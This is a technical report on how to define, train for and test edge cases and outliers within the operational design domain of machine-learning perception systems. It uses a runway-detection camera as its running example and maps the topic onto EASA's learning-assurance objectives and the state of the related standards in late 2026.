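# Edge cases and outliers in the operational design domain of machine-learning perception: how to define, train for and test them

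## The operational design domain, and where edge cases and outliers lie

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions in which a machine-learning component has to work, such as the light, the weather, the distance to the object and the viewing angle. Safety engineers rely on it because they cannot predict how a trained model will behave in a given situation by reading it line by line, as they would ordinary code. They can instead state the conditions, gather data that cover them, and test the component under them. Some conditions inside the domain are extreme or rare enough that ordinary data collection will miss them, so the developer has to add them to the data deliberately. Other conditions lie outside the domain, and the system has to recognise them when they occur.

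A perception model converts sensor data, usually images, into a description of the surroundings. The example used throughout is a model that marks the runway in each frame from a forward-looking camera on an aircraft approaching to land. The model learns what a runway looks like from example images rather than from hand-written rules. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a large set of these images, so its behaviour depends on which images the set contains. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives a simple example of what can go wrong. Camera images from rainy days have different statistics from images taken in sunshine, so a vehicle trained only on sunny days may well struggle in rain. For that vehicle, an image taken in rain is an out-of-distribution (OoD) input, meaning an input unlike the data from which the model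 learned. The operational design domain (ODD), not the training data, determines whether the model ought to cope with rain.

### From road vehicles to aircraft

The term came from the car industry. The engineering body SAE International, in its J3016 classification of driving automation, defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a vehicle or driving feature. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, writes that an ODD may restrict environment, geography and time of day, and may require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. One of his examples applies directly to runways: cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles, so the ODD has to include detail about lighting. If an ODD omits an important condition, engineers may never consider it in later safety work.

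Aviation defines the ODD in the opposite direction, starting with the whole aircraft. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which engineers first specify the operational domain (OD), which covers all foreseeable conditions in which the finished product must fulfil its missions. They then allocate the OD down through the layers of the design, as they do with any other requirement, and each layer receives its own ODD. The lowest layer is the ML constituent, a group of hardware or software items that contains one or more trained models together with their pre-processing and post-processing.

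The allocated domain may be smaller than the original, to keep the design feasible, or larger, to add robustness. For example, an aircraft that lands by day and night might carry a runway camera whose ODD covers only daylight. The model inside the constituent can have an even narrower domain.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the OD and the constituent's ODD central to its approach, but Werner et al. (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, found that developers had no further guidance on defining them. Stefani et al. (2026) add that an ODD is often just a list, which falls far short of demonstrating in practice that the data cover it.

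### Parameters, ranges and ranges that depend on each other

An ODD consists of parameters, each with a range of allowed values and, where relevant, a distribution showing how often the values occur. Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe the world outside the aircraft, such as rain or dust. For a camera, they also include brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters include altitude, pitch and roll. System health parameters specify whether the component must keep working when, for example, a sensor fails.

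Suppose the runway camera has three parameters, with limits invented for illustration:

- distance to the start of the runway, from 0.5 to 6 km
- visibility, at least 4 km
- height of the sun above the horizon, at least 5°

Taken separately, these ranges form a box. The ODD is only the part of that box where distance does not exceed visibility, because a camera cannot find a runway hidden by haze. When visibility is 4 km, for example, the range for distance ends at 4 km.

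The slice also creates a new part of the ODD's boundary. For an aircraft 5 km away in 5 km of visibility, neither value is at the end of its listed range, but a little more haze would put the aircraft outside the ODD. This is an edge case because the distance is at the limit for that visibility. A developer who samples only the ends of the listed ranges will miss it.

### Six categories of data

Kaakai and colleagues classify data points by their position relative to the ODD and by whether that position is legitimate. The runway examples use the limits above.

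| Category | Meaning | Runway-camera example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | A correct point in the interior of the ODD | 3 km out, visibility 9 km, sun at 40° |
| Edge case | A valid point with exactly one parameter at its limit | The same approach with the sun at 5° |
| Corner case, feasible | Parameters at their limits together, inside the ODD | 2 km out, visibility 4 km, sun at 5° |
| Corner case, infeasible | Limits that the ODD does not allow together, which makes the point an outlier | 6 km out, visibility 4 km |
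| Outlier | A point outside the ODD | 0.8 km out in fog, visibility 1 km |
| Inlier | A wrong point that a data-handling error has placed inside the ODD | A frame from 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) out, stored as 5 km |
| Novelty | A point inside the ODD as written that a missing parameter would have excluded | 3 km out in clear air, with snow hiding the runway surface |

The paper defines corner cases inconsistently. Its formal definition requires "at least one" parameter to take an extreme value, but its later description of infeasible corner cases requires two or more to do so simultaneously. The formal definition cannot be quite right, because it would make every edge case a corner case too, and the paper also states that the categories are disjoint for any one allocation. Below, a corner case always has two or more parameters at extreme values.

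Kaakai and colleagues place feasible corner cases at the vertices of the ODD, and add that a domain with no vertices, such as an oval, has no feasible corner cases. This description agrees with the two-or-more reading, in which a corner case has at least two parameters at their limits, when the ODD has two parameters but not when it has three. In a plain three-parameter box, edge cases lie on the six faces, points with two parameters at their limits lie along the twelve lines where faces meet, and only the eight vertices have all three at their limits. The two-or-more reading includes the lines as well as the vertices, which suits a test planner better because low sun in poor visibility deserves attention at any distance.

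Inliers and novelties are hard to detect because their recorded values look normal. The misfiled frame in the table has a plausible distance attached, and the snow-covered runway satisfies every limit in the document. Kaakai and colleagues doubt that monitoring in operation can catch novelties. They argue that engineers would already have made the relevant feature a parameter if they had been able to detect it. The remaining option is to search thoroughly for missing parameters during development.

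A missing parameter can also make the ODD too narrow. The 5° sun limit exists because of glare, but it also excludes approaches with a low sun behind the aircraft, where glare may not be a problem. If the ODD included the sun's bearing relative to the camera, some of these outliers would be nominal.

A point's category also depends on which ODD it is judged against. Suppose the runway constituent accepts frames with the sun as low as 2°, but its pre-processing sends frames with the sun below 5° to another function instead of the model. A frame with the sun at 3° is then an outlier for the model but nominal for the constituent. Kaakai and colleagues make the same point with an aircraft's take-off envelope. Anyone who calls a frame an outlier should therefore say which ODD it falls outside.

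### At the limit, rare, or hard for the model

Outside this taxonomy, "edge case" rarely has such a geometric meaning. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, surveyed the field and found it hard to identify a unified definition, partly because any threshold for "rare" depends on the system, its ODD and the applicable regulations. People tend to use the term for three different properties: lying at the limit of a range, being rare in operation, and being hard for the model.

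The first two can look similar, as the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI shows. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) defines the term as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value", and BSI's *Corner case* (2020) extends this to a combination of two or more values. Kaakai and colleagues make a similar split between one parameter and several, but their definitions are based on limits rather than rarity. A value at its limit need not be rare. At a high-latitude airport in winter, a sun 5° above the horizon may be ordinary midday light. Conversely, mist that cuts visibility to 4.5 km under a high summer sun might be very unusual, although neither value is at its limit. Under the taxonomy of Kaakai and colleagues, that second frame would count as nominal, and there would be no reason to look for it. This report calls such a case a "rare combination", meaning a joint setting inside the ODD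 that seldom occurs, whether or not any value is extreme.

UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, also defines edge cases partly by rarity. Its current edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). UL developed the standard with Philip Koopman, whose own definition predates it. Koopman, Kane and Black's *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) defines an edge case as a rare situation that still "needs specific design attention" for the system to deal with it safely. Connected Automated Driving's workshop note *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) connects that definition with UL 4600, while Kaakai and colleagues state that their own concept of an edge case differs from the standard's.

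For Koopman, Kane and Black, a situation stops being an edge case once engineers have identified and handled it, whereas a sun at 5° stays at the limit of the runway camera's ODD however well the model performs. They also define a corner case differently, as a combination of normal operating parameters, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian. It becomes an edge case only if it is infrequent and the combination produces a new effect on the system. Rahmani and colleagues draw a similar distinction, and their example of a corner case is moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking. In the terms used here, both examples are rare combinations if no value is at its limit.

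Whether a case is difficult depends partly on the model. Koopman, Kane and Black acknowledge that an unremarkable light haze can make perception fail. Koopman's later essay goes further and treats anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, even if it is common on the road. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) also works from the data distribution, without a manual specification.

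Machine-learning researchers have made the idea of difficulty precise with a definition based on loss, the numerical penalty for a wrong output. A relevant input $x$ is a corner case if

$$\min_{\hat{y}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, w \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y) \mid x \,\right] > \tau$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, $y$ the true answer, $\ell$ the loss, $w$ a weight for how much the case matters to the task, and $\tau$ a threshold the developer picks. The left-hand side is the expected weighted loss of the best available prediction.

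Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and the probability that a patch of the image is the runway is 0.8. The best prediction is "runway", with an expected loss of 0.2. If a frame taken 1 km out has a weight of 5, its weighted loss is 1.0. If a frame taken 6 km out has a weight of 1, its weighted loss is 0.2. With $\tau$ at 0.5, only the nearer frame is a corner case, even if no ODD parameter is near its limit.

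This definition is useful for deciding which data to collect next, because it identifies inputs that matter and that the model may still get wrong. It is much less suited to writing requirements. In practice the probabilities have to come from a model, so the set of corner cases depends on how well calibrated that model is and changes when it is retrained. The choice of weights and threshold is also a judgement about the task. The limits of the operational design domain, by contrast, can go into a test plan before anyone has collected an image, and an assessor can check them against the document. Rarity falls between the two, because establishing it takes operational records. A developer will want all three kinds of information, but should record which one put each frame on the list.

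### Statistical outliers and outliers from the domain

"Outlier" also has two meanings. In statistics, it is a point far from most of the data. In the ODD sense, it is a point outside the stated domain, even if many other points lie near it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) mixes the statistical and ODD vocabularies by describing edge cases as statistical outliers that are rare in normal operation and lie on the boundaries of the ODD. Some edge cases fit that description, but the midday winter sun does not, and the summer mist is rare but not on any boundary.

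Koopman notes that isolated data points can still be a legitimate part of the real-world distribution. Pavement can be slippery in dry weather, for instance after an oil spill, but such events are so rare that the training data may contain no example. A similar case for the runway camera is the feasible corner case with visibility of 4 km and the sun at 5°. A year of recordings might include only a handful of such frames, far from all the others but still inside the ODD. Recordings from a foggy coastal airport could include thousands of tightly clustered frames at 1 km visibility, all outside the ODD. A filter that removes statistical outliers would discard the rare frames inside the ODD and keep the common ones outside it.

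"Anomaly" is no safer as a substitute, because its meaning also varies between papers. Kaakai and colleagues use it to cover outliers, inliers and novelties. Rahmani and colleagues use it for data that deviate significantly from what is expected, and they note that a strange object far from the road can be an anomaly without posing any challenge to the vehicle.

### What goes into training and what stays out

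Where a data point lies relative to the ODD determines how it is used. Edge cases, feasible corner cases and rare combinations all lie inside the ODD, and are together called edge-case conditions from here on. They go into both the training data and the test data, with separate samples for each. Kaakai and colleagues require the model to behave correctly on edge cases and feasible corner cases, as it must on nominal data, so poor performance on either is a failure to meet requirements.

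Outliers, including infeasible corner cases, stay out of the model's training data because they fall outside the function the model has to learn. Developers should still collect them for testing. Hawkins requires evidence that a vehicle detects when its defined conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, and developers can test that detection only with examples from outside the domain. For the runway camera, the fog frames belong in a separate test set, where the system passes if it recognises the fog and does not rely on the model's runway position.

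## What EASA's guidance asks for edge cases and for outliers

EASA sets out what it expects from developers in a Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, and published the second issue in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist a person and Level 2 systems work in a team with one, so the paper covers a runway camera that helps a pilot line up for landing. It is fair to infer from the text that training data should include edge cases, but wrong to say as a general rule that it should exclude outliers. Summaries of the paper commonly say that EASA requires both, but "requires" is too strong for either.

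### Objectives and means of compliance

EASA wrote the paper as a series of numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. An objective states what the applicant "should" do, usually in one sentence. Many objectives come with an "anticipated means of compliance" (MOC), which describes how an applicant could meet it.

Eight objectives matter most for edge cases and outliers. DA-02, DA-03 and DA-04 concern the specification, DM-01, DM-04 and DM-07 concern the data, and LM-12 and LM-13 concern tests of the trained model. Only DA-02 touches on the subject in the objective itself, which calls for detection of OoD inputs. The terms "edge case", "corner case" and "outlier" appear only in the MOCs, not in any of the eight objectives.

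### The specification: DA-02, DA-03 and DA-04

In DA-02, EASA asks the applicant to capture the requirements for the ML constituent. EASA's list of operational requirements includes monitoring the ODD, monitoring performance, detecting OoD input data and recording data. DA-02 has no MOC.

ODD monitoring differs from OoD detection. For the runway camera, an ODD monitor might take the visibility from a weather report and reject anything below 4 km. An OoD detector would instead examine the image and estimate how closely it resembles the training data. The ODD monitor would accept a snow-covered runway because no parameter describes snow, but the OoD detector might flag it. Kaakai and colleagues' doubts about catching novelties in operation apply less to the detector, because it needs no named parameter. However, if the training data contain few frames with the sun at 5°, the detector may wrongly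 reject a valid frame that the constituent has to handle.

DA-03 asks for the set of ODD parameters, traced to the parameters of the OD where applicable. The data categories come in the MOC, which asks applicants to pay particular attention to these tasks as they iterate through the learning phase:

- defining nominal data
- identifying edge cases and corner cases, in preparation for work on the model's stability
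- defining infeasible corner cases
- detecting and removing inliers
- detecting and managing novelties
- defining outliers so that the applicant can detect and manage them

These categories come from Kaakai and colleagues. Under their list, the developer removes only inliers. This makes sense, because an inlier, such as the frame with the misrecorded distance, gives the model a false example. A fog frame with a correct record accurately shows a condition outside the ODD, and the developer can use it elsewhere.

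EASA also allows an ODD range to be narrower than the corresponding OD range, to keep the design within conditions where the model performs as required. Suppose the runway model keeps failing in low sun, and the developer raises the minimum sun elevation from 5° to 8°. Frames at 5°, which were edge cases that the model had to handle, become outliers that the system has to recognise. The model's test results will improve, but the aircraft may still have to land when the sun is below 8°. Tracing each ODD range back to the OD exposes this gap. Under a related objective, DA-07, experts review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies, and can question the new limit.

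In DA-04, EASA asks for data quality requirements (DQRs) for all the data used in training, testing and verification. These include requirements on the completeness and representativeness of the data sets and on the independence of the training, validation and test sets. (The validation set is for comparing candidate models during training.) EASA doesn't say how many edge-case frames are enough, so the applicant has to propose a number and defend it.

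DA-04 also lists the accuracy and resolution of the data, and its MOC asks applicants to characterise both for each type of data that represents an ODD parameter. Resolution determines whether a developer can find the edge cases. If weather records give visibility to the nearest kilometre, a frame filed under 4 km could have had any visibility from 3.5 to 4.5 km, and half of that interval is outside the ODD. A folder of "edge cases at 4 km" would then contain outliers even if every frame had been filed correctly.

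### Collecting and cleaning the data: DM-01, DM-04 and DM-07

Under DM-01, the applicant identifies data sources and collects data "in accordance with the defined ODD" for the training, validation and test sets. Edge-case conditions are inside the ODD, so this objective, together with the completeness requirement in DA-04, is the main basis for saying that EASA wants them in the training data. Neither objective requires extra copies or a higher share of them. Adding more may even conflict with representativeness, and developers have to resolve that conflict when they compose the training set.

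If the collected data fall short, EASA suggests augmentation, such as rotating, flipping or cropping images, or adding synthetic data. Flipping a midday image only gives another midday image, so to cover an edge case such as the sun 5° above the horizon, a developer has to fly at the right hour or simulate the scene.

Under DM-04, the applicant should define and document the pre-processing. One sentence in its MOC lists the "identification and management" of outliers among the cleaning steps, for example keeping them, capping them or "sometimes removing them", depending on the effect on the DQRs. This sentence probably causes the most confusion about outliers.

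Capping replaces a value beyond a limit with the limit itself. It can be reasonable for a column of numbers with a few implausible spikes, which suggests that "outlier" has its statistical meaning here. Capping is a bad idea for the ODD parameters attached to an image. In the fog frame from 0.8 km out, for example, visibility is 1 km. If a script caps that value at the lower limit of 4 km, the recorded parameters match a valid approach, but the image still shows fog. The developer has turned an outlier into an inlier, the one category that EASA explicitly wants removed.

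Handling missing values, another cleaning step in the same MOC, carries a similar risk. EASA allows the applicant to delete the row or fill the gap, generally with the mean. If average visibility in the data set is 15 km, a fog frame with no visibility value is then recorded as a clear-weather frame. The same happens to a valid frame taken at exactly 4 km if its value is missing, and the developer loses an edge case. EASA asks for a mechanism that keeps the data compliant with the DQRs after every transformation. For the runway camera, that mechanism would need to compare the altered record with the image or the original weather report, because the altered record looks normal.

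DM-07 asks for verification of the data throughout the process. Its MOC covers several properties, and each affects edge cases or outliers:

- **Completeness.** The applicant reviews the data sets against the ODD, for example by dividing the domain into cells and counting the points in each.
- **Representativeness.** One suggested technique is a function that should give a high probability for in-distribution data sets and a low one for OoD data sets. Checking it takes some OoD data, so a developer who has deleted all of it cannot use this technique.
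- **Accuracy.** EASA counts mistakes in the "removal of presupposed outliers" among the sources of error that applicants should look for.
- **Traceability.** Applicants should be able to trace each data set back to its source and reproduce every operation. An assessor could then ask which frames a filter discarded.
- **Independence.** For safety-related applications, the test set should share no data point with the training or validation set. Ideally it consists of real data, with synthetic data where appropriate, such as data "at the limit or beyond flight envelope".

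The flight envelope in the last example is the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres for which engineers designed the aircraft. It differs from a camera's ODD, but the example shows that EASA expects some test data to come from conditions too dangerous or too unusual to fly.

### Testing the model: LM-12 and LM-13

LM-12 concerns stability, meaning that a small disturbance of the input should not cause a large change in the output. The objective asks applicants to verify stability across the whole ODD. The MOC specifies disturbances that the applicant anticipates in operation, such as sensor noise, and calls for nominal cases, singular points, edge cases and corner cases. (In mathematics, a singular point is one where a function stops behaving smoothly.)

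For the runway camera, a tester could take a valid frame with the sun at 5°, add the noise the camera produces in service, and measure how far the predicted runway outline moves. The tester would repeat this for other frames at the limit and in the interior of the ODD. A model may tolerate the noise at midday but miss one side of the runway in low sun, and an average over all frames would hide this difference. Under the related objective LM-02, the applicant chooses the metrics and acceptable levels, and the size of the disturbance should be representative of the ODD.

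LM-13 concerns robustness in adverse conditions. The MOC again calls for singular points and for edge or corner cases within the ODD, with snow and fog as examples for computer vision. Fog is an edge case in EASA's example but an outlier for the runway camera because of its 4 km limit, so the same weather condition can fall into either category.

The same MOC adds two sets of tests, one of OoD cases and one of "adversarial" cases. Adversarial cases do not come from the requirements but may still affect the expected behaviour. An example is an image that an optimisation algorithm has altered until the model fails. EASA says developers could add such adversarial inputs to the collected data and retrain the model to make it more robust, but it suggests nothing similar for OoD cases.

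EASA warns that correcting or augmenting the data in response to test results may invalidate the test set, and the applicant may then need a new, independent one. This is especially difficult for edge cases when real examples are scarce. If a team has only twelve real frames with low sun and poor visibility, and moves them into training after the model fails on them, it has none left to test the retrained model.

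LM-13 also does not define what counts as a pass on an OoD input. It applies to the trained model, which may return a runway position for any image, while another part of the constituent may be responsible for recognising fog. Under DA-10, however, applicants should verify every requirement captured for the constituent, including the OoD detection from DA-02. Testers can therefore run the fog frames through the model alone to see whether it reports a runway in the wrong place, and then through the complete constituent to see whether it withholds that position.

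Applicants repeat much of this work on the inference model, the version converted to run on the target hardware. IMP-09 covers the model's stability and IMP-10 covers its robustness. Under the MOC for IMP-10, applicants should again address edge or corner cases and OoD cases.

Two closing checks deal with coverage. Under the MOC for DM-08, applicants are to reassess the ODD and confirm that the test set covers all of it. Under the MOC for LM-16, they are to evaluate model performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. The runway camera has three pairs: distance with visibility, distance with sun height, and visibility with sun height. Covering them all will expose many corner cases with two parameters at their limits, but it does not guarantee a test with all three at their limits or with a rare combination of three individually ordinary values.

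### What EASA asks for each category

The table summarizes these duties. "Implied" means that the duty follows from a general request, such as one for completeness, and that the guidance does not name the category.

| Category | Specification | Training data | Testing | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Define (DA-03) | Collect in line with the ODD (DM-01) | Test stability (LM-12) | Monitor the ODD and performance (DA-02) |
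| Edge case or feasible corner case | Identify (DA-03) | Include, implied by completeness (DA-04, DM-01, DM-07) | Test stability and robustness (LM-12, LM-13) | Same as nominal, implied |
| Rare combination | No separate duty | Include, implied by completeness | Cover all pairs of parameters (LM-16), which reaches only some | Same as nominal, implied |
| Infeasible corner case | Define (DA-03) | Treat as an outlier, implied | Use as an OoD case, implied (LM-13) | Detect, implied by ODD monitoring (DA-02) |
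| Outlier | Define (DA-03) | Keep, cap or sometimes remove (DM-04) | Use in OoD test cases, implied (LM-13) | Detect, implied by ODD monitoring and OoD detection (DA-02) |
| Inlier | Plan how to detect it, implied (DA-03) | Detect and remove (DA-03) | Remove from test data too, implied (DM-07) | No separate duty |
| Novelty | Review the parameters for gaps, implied (DA-07) | Detect and manage (DA-03) | Reassess the ODD, implied (DM-08) | OoD detection may catch some (DA-02) |

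The testing entries for outliers and infeasible corner cases involve some interpretation, because an outlier is not quite the same as an OoD input. EASA contrasts OoD cases with edge cases "within the ODD", so outliers are the obvious candidates for OoD cases. A careful test set would also include unfamiliar inputs from inside the ODD, such as a runway with markings that never appear in the training images.

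### Edge cases in, outliers out?

DM-01 is the best argument for keeping outliers out of the training set. If the applicant collects training data in accordance with the ODD, points outside the ODD have no obvious place in that set. Kaakai and colleagues take the same position, and it is a sensible default for the runway camera. If a developer wants the model to learn from conditions beyond those expected in service, extending the ODD is cleaner than leaving outliers in the data. In exceptional cases, EASA allows one or a few ODD ranges to extend beyond the OD to improve the model's performance. The extra frames are then inside the ODD, and the tests have to cover them too.

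But this default does not require applicants to delete every outlier, and such a requirement would be hard to reconcile with other parts of the Concept Paper. EASA accepts that an applicant may buy a ready-trained model. The data management objectives then apply to the test set, and the applicant may be unable to access the training images, let alone clean them. Stability and robustness tests are still required, either on the trained model or, if the supplier delivers a finished inference model, on that model.

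EASA also provides for transfer learning, in which a developer retrains a model for a task other than the one it was first trained for. A runway model might start from a network that learned to recognise edges and colours in photographs of cats and furniture. Those photographs are far outside the runway camera's ODD, but the network's early layers may still be useful. EASA applies its data objectives to the new task and asks the applicant to assess whether the old and new ODDs are compatible.

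Outliers are also worth storing because they may fall inside a later ODD. If an applicant wants to use an approved function at another airport, EASA expects the ODD limits to change, and data collection, LM-12 and LM-13 then apply again. If the new airport is so far north that the sun limit has to drop from 5° to 2°, frames at 3° are no longer outliers, and a developer who kept them with accurate records already has some of the data needed.

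EASA's guidance supports "Edge cases in" better, though it mentions edge cases most directly in connection with tests. A developer could train on a data set with a few frames near each limit and still claim to have followed DM-01. The tests in LM-12 and LM-13 would show whether those few frames were enough.

### Legal status in late 2026

The latest status reports, from September and October 2026, show that neither the European rules nor the main industry standard is final.

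The Concept Paper is not binding. EASA says in the foreword that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and offers it as an aid for applicants until formal rules or acceptable means of compliance exist. However, EASA may refer to the material in an individual project through a Certification Review Item, a formal record of a certification issue and its resolution. An applicant who has agreed to the text that way will find it much harder to treat as optional.

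When EASA announced Issue 02, it said that a rulemaking task, RMT.0742, would turn the guidance into generic rules and acceptable means of compliance. On 10 November 2025, EASA published the first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, as a draft for public comment. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Its scope is close to that of Issue 02. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning.

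Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual aviation domains, but AVweb still described it as a future step. Until EASA completes this process, a developer can use NPA 2025-07 to prepare but does not have to comply with it.

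EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. Because the guidance is changing, a certification plan that relies on the wording of DA-03 or LM-13 should record which issue it used.

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested questions that regulators could ask applicants early on. One is whether the validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions".

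The industry standard is behind schedule. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation equipment standards, is preparing it with SAE International as ED-324/ARP6983. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. When June came, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report. In late October, EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

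The delay matters because, under the MOC for DA-03, the definition of ODD parameters should come from "relevant industry standards". In the MOC for DA-04, EASA also anticipates refinements from this working group. The data categories used here come from a paper whose first author, Fateh Kaakai, is one of the group's chairs, so the standard may well sort data in a similar way. Until it is published, applicants have to choose their own parameters and limits and justify them to EASA.

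## Deciding which conditions belong in the domain

A developer can draw up an ODD in four steps: list parameters from the operational domain (OD), translate them into properties of the sensor data, set ranges and dependencies, and decide whether each doubtful condition belongs in the ODD. The last step determines which frames count as edge cases and which as outliers, so the developer should write down the reason for each decision.

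### Listing the parameters

Werner et al. at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) begin with a concept of operations, which describes the users, their tasks and typical situations, including some in which the system has left the conditions it was built for. The developer then defines the OD and breaks the system down into functions. After identifying which functions use machine learning, the developer writes an ODD for each ML constituent.

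The DLR framework sorts the parameters of the OD into scenery (such as terrain), environment (such as weather and radio links) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the aircraft itself). The constituent's ODD adds operating parameters for influences from the rest of the system, such as sensor error. Any parameter missing from the list is assumed to have no effect, so leaving snow off the list for a runway detector means assuming that snow doesn't affect it. The developer has to check such assumptions.

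The parameters go into a table that follows the format of ISO 34503, an automotive standard. Each row marks a parameter as included or excluded and gives its values and unit. At the constituent level, two more columns give the distribution of the values and the sensor that supplies them. A parameter with no sensor listed still needs attention. For example, a runway detector may have no sensor that reports the weather, but the developer still has to record the weather during data collection to show that the images cover it.

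Werner et al. applied the framework to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system with one constituent for vertical advice and another for horizontal advice. The OD covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 ft, but the vertical constituent needs only the difference in altitude between two aircraft. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 ft per minute, so two aircraft can close a gap of 10,000 ft within the system's 60-second look-ahead. The ODD therefore allows relative altitudes from −10,000 to 10,000 ft. The greatest horizontal distance in the ODD is about 122,000 ft, or 20 nautical miles, which two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each together cover in a minute. This distance also matches the minimum radio range in the OD.

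Other entries are less convincing. The ODD sets the pilot's reaction time to 0 seconds, a simplification Werner et al. took from earlier research. Read literally, this puts every encounter with a human pilot outside the ODD. Most cells in the distribution column are also empty because the developer has yet to collect the data needed to fill them. The case study fully met eight of the eleven requirements that Werner et al. drew from EASA's objectives. It partly met the other three, including the one on the set of ODD parameters.

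### From the approach path to the image

A runway detector receives pixels, so limits on weather and flight path need a counterpart in the image. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, worked this out for LARD, an open set of runway images from simulators and real landings. They started with a cone of allowed approaches to the aiming point, a marking 300 m beyond the start of the runway:

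- distance to the aiming point, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km)
- descent angle, from 2.2° to 3.8°
- lateral angle, up to 4° either side of the runway's centreline
- yaw and roll, up to 10° either way, and pitch, from −8° to 0°

For each position, one matrix then converts the runway's corners into coordinates centred on the camera, and a second projects them onto pixels in the image.

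Some dependencies are visible in this projection but not in the list. If the camera sees 12° to either side, an aircraft 4° to the right of the centreline with its nose turned 10° to the right has the aiming point 14° to its left, outside the picture. Both angles are within their ranges, but the detector cannot use the resulting image. The near end of the cone has a similar problem. At 150 m from the aiming point, the aircraft has already passed the start of the runway, but Cappi and colleagues also require the whole runway to be visible. The distance therefore has to exceed 300 m, and by more if the camera cannot look straight down.

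Weather is harder to translate into image properties because no formula links the two. Cappi and colleagues suggest ranges for contrast and brightness, with a rationale for each. A developer should check these limits against real frames, because a limit meant to exclude haze could exclude a valid approach to a pale runway on dry ground, where contrast may also be low.

Experts can also list what a person looks for in the picture. For a runway, Cappi and colleagues consider the four-sided shape, the clear border and the main markings essential. A control tower or tyre marks may help, but the model must work without them. The colour of the surrounding vegetation should have no influence, and a central divider with cars on either side indicates a road rather than a runway. These lists help define the ODD, which needs to state how worn the markings can be. It needs no limit on vegetation, but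 the data should include a variety of it. The lists also depend on distance, because markings that are essential at 500 m may be invisible from several kilometres away.

Cappi and colleagues then turned the ODD into data quality requirements covering the suitability of the source, completeness, representativeness and accuracy. When they checked LARD, they found few images in which the runway filled a large part of the frame, and warned that this could bias the model close to landing. Real footage came with the time to landing instead of the distance, so a developer cannot tell whether a frame lies within the distance limits without an estimate of speed.

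They narrowed their ODD as the work went on, first to runways with stripes across the start, positions inside the approach cone of only one runway, and images with nothing in front of the runway. They then restricted it to clear daylight because their image source, Google Earth Studio, could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. That reason no longer applied once they added Microsoft Flight Simulator. A developer should therefore note whether each limit comes from the aircraft's mission, the sensor or the available tools, and report the limit to the system's designers, who may not be able to accept it.

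Later work on the same task has changed the limits again. *LARD 2.0* (2026) extends the ODD to airports with several runways but tightens the cone, because some sampled positions were unrealistic for a landing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) keeps the rules requiring a single runway and full visibility, and describes removing training images that break them.

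### Writing down the dependencies

The DLR table can hold only the full range of each parameter, so it cannot express a limit that depends on another parameter, as Werner et al. acknowledge. It also cannot describe changes over time. A developer who uses the table should write the dependencies beside it as inequalities, such as $d \le V$ for the runway camera's rule about distance and visibility. A test plan based on the table alone would require the detector to find runways hidden by haze.

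### Five questions for a doubtful condition

The published frameworks spread the relevant checks over several stages of development. For a single condition, they come down to five questions:

1. **Is it physically possible?** If two limits cannot occur together, the developer need not look for real examples. A faulty sensor can still report such values, so a simple range check remains useful.
2. **Is it foreseeable in service?** Rarity alone does not justify leaving a condition out. If people who know the operation expect it to happen eventually, the developer has to include it or plan for it as an outlier.
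3. **Is the function meant to work in it?** The answer comes from the OD and the requirements for the constituent. Poor test results from the model do not change it.
4. **Can the sensor resolve it, and can the developer get enough data?** If not, the choices are a better sensor, more data (including simulated data) or a narrower ODD.
5. **If it stays outside, can the system detect it, and what takes over?** A developer who cannot answer this has to reconsider the exclusion or restrict where and when the aircraft may use the function.

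A condition belongs inside the ODD if the answer to each of the first four questions is yes.

People outside the machine-learning team also need to agree on which conditions are foreseeable. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) use a definition of foreseeable operating conditions "encompassing all known normal and abnormal conditions". They want customers, safety engineers, system engineers, AI engineers and regulators to specify and agree on these conditions at different levels of detail.

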